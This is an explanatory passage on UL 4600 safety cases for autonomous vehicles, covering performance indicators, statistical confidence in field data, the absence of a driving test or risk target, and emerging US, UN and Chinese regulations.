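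The calculation also relies heavily on the stops being independent, but one snowfall can stop many vans. Suppose each surprise snowfall stops four. An average of 1 stop per 10,000 trips then means one such snowfall per 40,000 trips, so the chance of at least one in the first 10,000 trips is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 per cent. If all four stops happened on the same evening, the developer has much less reason to reject the claimed rate.

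Chance also affects where the developer should set the threshold. If two stops in 10,000 trips counted as a violation, a fleet whose true rate was exactly the permitted one stop per 10,000 trips would set off a false alarm 26 per cent of the time. Waiting for four stops cuts this to 1.9 per cent, but a fleet with twice the permitted rate would then go undetected in about 86 per cent of such periods. Koopman and Kane discuss the same difficulty for a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be within the budget, so the developer has to look at the whole fleet's history to see whether it is part of a trend.

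A false claim about stops does not by itself make the van unsafe overall. If one stop in 2,000 injures someone, then raising the rate of stops from 1 to 4 per 10,000 trips raises the expected injuries from one per 20 million trips to one per 5 million. The safety case may or may not have enough margin to absorb that increase. A low count could also be misleading. A van that failed to recognize snow and drove on at full speed would record no stops, so its SPI would look excellent.

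### From a violation to a revised safety case

The developer now has to find out why the stops happened. *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy* (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020) recommends fixing the root cause of an SPI alert and using field data to improve the vehicle, the safety case and the risk evaluation. In the invented example, suppose the four stops happened on different days, all in a hilly suburb. The dispatchers had been using the forecast for the airport, which lies 200 metres lower and gets rain when the suburb gets snow.

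The developer can respond before the repair is ready. Ratiu and colleagues list temporary restrictions that range from lower speeds and smaller operating areas to grounding the fleet. Here, the dispatchers could keep vans out of the hills on cold, wet days. The lasting repair might be a local forecast, which would not require changing the van's software.

The safety case also needs repair because it assumed that one forecast was accurate for the whole city. The developer should replace that assumption with a claim about each district and supply evidence for it. A new leading SPI could count the days when a district had snow that was not forecast, whether or not a van was there. The developer should also search the rest of the case for other arguments that used the airport's weather, such as those about fog or ice.

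If the developer raised the permitted rate from 1 to 5, the violation would disappear without any of this work. That might be legitimate if the developer could show that the overall risk was still acceptable with five stops. But an independent assessor ought to be suspicious of a threshold raised just after the vehicle exceeded it.

### Updating confidence with field data

An SPI is either met or violated, but confidence in a claim usually changes by degrees. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate that change. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses Bayesian inference, which combines earlier evidence with new observations. Its example is an aircraft that taxis itself along a runway and should switch off its learned vision system when that system becomes unreliable.

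In 32 invented flight tests, the switch-off works 24 times, for an estimated reliability of 0.75. The operator then relaxes the rule so that aircraft can clear the runway sooner, and the switch-off meets its original requirement in only 6 of the next 10 taxi operations. The combined estimate falls to (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or 0.71. After Denney and Pai also update how often the runway markings are obscured, the estimated probability of running off the side of the runway rises by 49 per cent. The risk stays in the same broad category, so an operator who looked only at categories would miss the increase.

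A second relaxation, of emergency braking, raises the probability to about 15 times its original value and violates the safety target, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of margin practical drift. Their method can reveal it before an accident, but assumes that the tests were representative of real operation and the trials were independent. It also passes only the average estimates through the risk model, leaving out their uncertainty.

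Four failures in ten new tests lowered the reliability estimate only from 0.75 to 0.71, because it was still based mostly on older tests. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) deliberately gives violations more weight. It divides opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Belief increases slowly during periods without violations, but a violation immediately shifts some of it to disbelief.

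A trial of the method used a system that detects traffic cones. In earlier tests, the system had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7 per cent. The SPI was calculated on simulated driving in groups of ten frames, with a violation counted whenever the system missed at least half the nearby cones in a frame. Belief in the detection claim fell as soon as violations appeared and recovered slowly afterwards. A short night-time run produced too little evidence, so considerable uncertainty remained.

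A number that falls quickly and recovers slowly suits a claim that people's lives depend on, but it is not an ordinary probability of safety. The method also assumes that the groups of frames are independent, although a cone hidden behind a truck can stay hidden from one group to the next. The simulator had the position of every cone, whereas a real car usually can't detect that it has missed one, so the developer would need another sensor or a human reviewer to find the error.

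### Reusing old evidence after a change

Developers often change the software or move into a new area before they have much field data. Throwing away the old evidence would be wasteful, but treating it as if nothing had changed could be dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of the old evidence a developer can keep when the operating conditions change but the vehicle does not.

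Their example is a vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and must now drive there in summer. They want to support the claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, where a scenario is a short sequence of traffic events. For each season separately, they assume 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. They also assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. Many different sets of prior beliefs fit these assumptions, and the method reports the lowest confidence any of them gives.

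With 200 summer scenarios and no failures, confidence in the claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 per cent. About 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would have the same effect. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer driving is no riskier than winter driving.

The same reasoning could apply to a new city if the developer had good reason to think it was no more dangerous than the old one. A company moving from Phoenix to Boston would struggle to argue this for winter driving. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle has not failed in either setting, and an assessor could dispute the 80 and 90 per cent figures, which are judgements.

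Software changes are harder, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave them to future work. Because retraining can introduce new failures, a thousand failure-free trips with the old network may be poor evidence about the new one. UL 4600 requires developers to reduce the risks of software updates and, as Ratiu and colleagues note, to consider whether the SPIs need updating. The standard also requires them to record which vehicle configuration produced each set of SPI data. Without that record, developers could average results from two different systems while a fleet is being updated and miss a problem in one of them.

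## Why there is no driving test or target safety level

### What the standard leaves out

A developer can conform to UL 4600 without putting the vehicle through a driving test or showing that it meets any particular death rate. When Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced the first edition, it named four things that the standard does not provide:

- Pass/fail criteria for performance, such as a maximum crash rate or a minimum detection rate.
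- An acceptable level of risk.
- Requirements for making ethical decisions about when to release a product, or about how the product should behave.
- Coverage of road testing, although the 2023 edition excludes prototype tests only to the degree that they rely on a human supervisor.

In the 2023 edition, UL treats liability for crashes and the level of risk that society will accept as legal and policy issues. It treats the comparison of different losses, such as one death against several serious injuries, as an ethical issue. Developers should refer to these topics where they matter to the safety case, but the standard gives no detailed guidance on them.

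### The argument against a driving test

People get a licence after a short drive with an examiner, so a similar test for software seems reasonable. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, explain why it would not be enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A licence test samples a few skills in ordinary traffic. It hardly examines how a driver copes with something new, such as a police officer waving cars onto the pavement.
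2. For people, the rest of the licensing system fills this gap indirectly. Minimum ages, supervised lessons and long experience of how human abilities develop make it reasonable to assume that someone who can merge and park also has some common sense.
3. Nobody has similar grounds for assuming this about software, which might perform every manoeuvre perfectly and still not understand the officer.
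4. A longer test would not close the gap, because somebody has to think of each situation before putting it in the test.
5. Driving on public roads would expose the vehicle to situations nobody had thought of. But fatal crashes are so rare that a developer could not drive far enough before release, and would have to start again after each software update.

Although passing a test cannot prove a vehicle safe enough, a test can still be useful. Koopman and Wagner call an operational test essential for confirming simulations and analyses. A test can also reveal that a car is not ready for the road. For example, an examiner could discover in an afternoon on a closed track that it drives past a stopped school bus. A regulator could sensibly require both a minimum test and a safety case. Another reason UL 4600 omits a test is that the standard is goal-based and covers many kinds of machine, and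 a test that suited a robotaxi would make little sense for a warehouse robot.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). The developer needs a distance so long that a vehicle with a rate of exactly one per 100 million would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a death:

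e^(−m / 100 million) = 0.05, so m = ln(20) × 100 million ≈ 300 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would need 75 years to cover 300 million miles. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 474 million miles. Even a vehicle twice as safe as the target would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering the original 300 million miles without a death.

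The required distance grows as the target gets stricter. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites official data published in 2022 and 2023 that put the death rate at one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. Showing with the same confidence that a vehicle beats these rates would take about 222 million and 575 million death-free miles, respectively. The paper also cites a survey in which people found self-driving cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Showing a fivefold improvement on the US rate would take about 1.1 billion death-free miles.

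Even these national rates may be the wrong comparison. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A robotaxi that kept to safe roads in good weather could do better than the national average and still be less safe than human drivers on the same roads. The average also includes drunk drivers and cars without modern safety equipment.

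Large fleets have made these distances more practical to drive. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, had driven only 74,000 miles without a human driver by September 2020. By 2023, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the combined robotaxi fleets of China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles. At an assumed 40,000 miles per vehicle per year, they would cover 320 million miles a year and would need about eleven months to drive the distance that would take the test fleet 75 years.

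However, those 8,000 vehicles belong to several companies and run different software. At the same assumed mileage, a company with 2,000 of them would cover 80 million miles a year. If it updated its software every month, it would drive fewer than 7 million miles on each version, or about 2 per cent of the distance required. The company could argue that most updates are small and that much of the old evidence still applies, but it would have to justify that claim in its safety case.

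Large fleets produce evidence about injuries and minor crashes much sooner, because these are far more common than deaths. Koopman and Widen caution that nobody yet knows how well minor crashes predict fatal ones. A faulty update or a citywide power cut could also affect hundreds of vehicles at once, whereas the calculation above assumes that each death is independent of the others.

Most importantly, this evidence is available only after release. Koopman and Wagner point out that developers can resolve the uncertainty only by deploying the vehicle, but the uncertainty is a reason not to deploy it. They propose releasing a vehicle when practicable testing and rigorous engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety, provided that the developer has a strong safety culture and will keep checking that expectation against field data such as SPIs. This is workable, but it makes other road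 users bear some of the uncertainty. Koopman and Widen note that exposing people to extra risk now so that later vehicles will be safer is ethically controversial.

### Is the definition of "safe" circular?

According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk, after mitigation, "at the item level as defined by the safety case". It defines "acceptable" as "sufficient to achieve the overall item risk as determined in the safety case". Both definitions depend on the safety case, which the developer writes, so the developer has considerable latitude.

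One hypothetical company sets a goal of at most one death per 200 million miles, and another accepts one per 50 million. Both write thorough safety cases that satisfy their assessors, and both companies' vehicles perform exactly as promised. After a billion miles each, the first company's vehicles have killed 5 people and the second's have killed 20. Both vehicles conform to UL 4600 and are "safe" as it defines the word.

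A vehicle can fail to meet the definitions. If the second company's vehicles had killed 60 people, its claim would have been false by its own measure. But "safe" here means that a vehicle meets its developer's goal, so a passenger cannot use the word to choose between the two companies' vehicles. Anyone who relies on conformance also needs to know the goal, which the developer may keep confidential.

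Companies are not completely free to choose their goals. Koopman and Wagner cite section 16 of the first edition for factors to consider, including the losses that comparable vehicles cause and whether pedestrians and other vulnerable people would face more risk. An assessor could reasonably ask the second company why it accepted four times as many deaths as its competitor. But if the company had a coherent answer, the assessor would have no number in the standard to overrule it with.

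### When total deaths fall but pedestrian deaths rise

A stricter goal would not solve every problem, because a total does not show who is harmed. Koopman and Widen imagine that automated driving halves all road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. In invented figures, a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, including 7,000 pedestrians, would then have 20,000, including 14,000 pedestrians. Deaths among all other road users would fall from 33,000 to 6,000. In SAE Update's *How safe is safe enough for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Koopman gives a more extreme version, in which total deaths halve but everyone still killed is a pedestrian.

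Someone who cares only about the total would welcome either outcome. Koopman and Widen also want fewer deaths, but they expect the public to reject a large transfer of risk, especially onto vulnerable people. The European Commission's ethics report on automated vehicles similarly recommended that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls. The pedestrians in the example have a fair complaint because they face a new danger so that people in cars can be safer. Their complaint is stronger if the developer could fix the cause but has not.

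Koopman and Widen therefore propose redefining "acceptable" to mean that a system "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. One constraint could limit total deaths and another could limit pedestrian deaths. Others might forbid rolling through stop signs or blocking fire engines, whatever the effect on total deaths. They would also redefine risk to include patterns of losses, and would avoid using the word "safe" on its own.

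This would make it harder for a developer to use a good average to hide a transfer of risk, and it would involve people besides the developer. Somebody would still have to choose what to do when their demands conflicted. In the example, a rule against any increase in pedestrian deaths would keep the vehicles off the road, and 20,000 more people would die each year until engineers fixed the problem. Waiting would be easy to defend if the repair took a month, but very hard to defend if it took ten years. The proposed definitions are intended to start a discussion.

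### What governments now require

The natural reply to these objections is that a standards panel of engineers, companies and other interested parties has no mandate to decide how many deaths a country should tolerate. The goal also varies by country. US and EU regulators look for the absence of unreasonable risk, while the United Kingdom wants risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A developer could use UL 4600 to argue that its product meets either goal. The reply is persuasive as long as governments set a level themselves, and four recent efforts show how far they have got.

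**The BUILD America 250 Act** is a US transport bill that would require a safety case for automated commercial trucks in interstate commerce. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, the safety case would have to conclude that the truck will provide an "equivalent or greater level of safety" compared with a human-driven one. The manufacturer would meet this standard through the safety case, not a set driving test, and would have to update the case before making significant changes. Office of Rep. Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* says the bill would also override state laws requiring a human driver in such trucks.

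A House committee approved the bill in May 2026, but *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) reported in November that the full House had never voted on it and was unlikely to before the new Congress in January. The bill would rule out a developer whose own safety target was worse than conventional trucking, but the comparison would depend heavily on which conventional truck was chosen. If a new automated truck has emergency braking and the average truck on the road does not, the braking could make up for software that drives worse than a person. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* reports another objection, that manufacturers would in effect certify themselves.

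**The UN rules** require both a safety case and tests. On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a matching template for others, including the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the template is not binding until a country writes it into its own law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had said the rules would take effect in about a month, but an official involved in drafting them told the news agency AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027.

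Under the UN rules, an automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer has to support this with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and an approval authority or designated assessor reviews the safety case. UL 4600 requires a weaker check, since its independent assessor may be an employee. But the UN drafters also avoided a single pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

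Manufacturers also have some say in the benchmark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that would require manufacturers to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, without presuming that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore aim for different levels of safety, but each would have to defend its choice to an authority.

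**China's mandatory standard**, which the industry ministry announced in August 2026, takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, but not automated parking. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests and improve their safety processes throughout a vehicle's life. The article does not mention a safety case. China may still require one, because its representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rules used the draft UN template, with more detailed provisions. That template includes a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

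**US federal rulemaking** is moving towards tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) planned to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. The agency had not yet asked for public comment, but aimed to finish before the end of President Trump's term. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wanted manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

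A safety case cannot offer that kind of certainty, because people can disagree about whether an argument is convincing. NHTSA could also test directly for two of the failures behind the plan. Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Writing a test for a problem nobody has foreseen would be much harder, so the planned tests would complement a safety case better than they would replace one.

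Morrison also told developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency crews, which Morrison called "not acceptable". This resembles the safety constraints Koopman and Widen propose, since a good overall crash record would not excuse a breach. None of the four efforts, as these sources describe them, sets a maximum number of deaths per mile. Governments have begun to choose what autonomous vehicles should be compared with, such as a careful driver or a conventional truck, but developers still have to do much of the work of turning that comparison into numbers.

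### Gatik and Waymo

Gatik, which runs automated delivery trucks for Walmart, Kroger and other companies in the United States and Canada, bases its safety case framework on UL 4600. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600 and has an interest in promoting it, quotes Gatik as calling the standard an "ideal foundation" because it addresses driverless operation without requiring a particular technology. Gatik's use of the standard does not show whether its trucks meet every requirement or how much risk the company accepts.

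Waymo developed its own method and said it found no single published approach to automated vehicle safety fully sufficient, though it considered many useful (Waymo, 2020). It described UL 4600 as a "suggested standard". Waymo organized its work into three layers: the hardware, the software's driving behaviour, and operations such as remote assistance and incident response. It tested driving behaviour in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, judging whether the car avoided crashes, completed trips without a driver and followed the rules of the road.

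Before each new deployment, Waymo examined the results for that software, vehicle and ODD. A board of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams resolved outstanding safety issues, and the company approved the deployment if it found no unreasonable risk. Much of this could serve as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case. The main difference is that UL 4600 would also require Waymo to work through an outside list of hazards and pitfalls and submit its argument to an independent assessor. In both approaches, the company decides how much risk is reasonable unless a regulator does.
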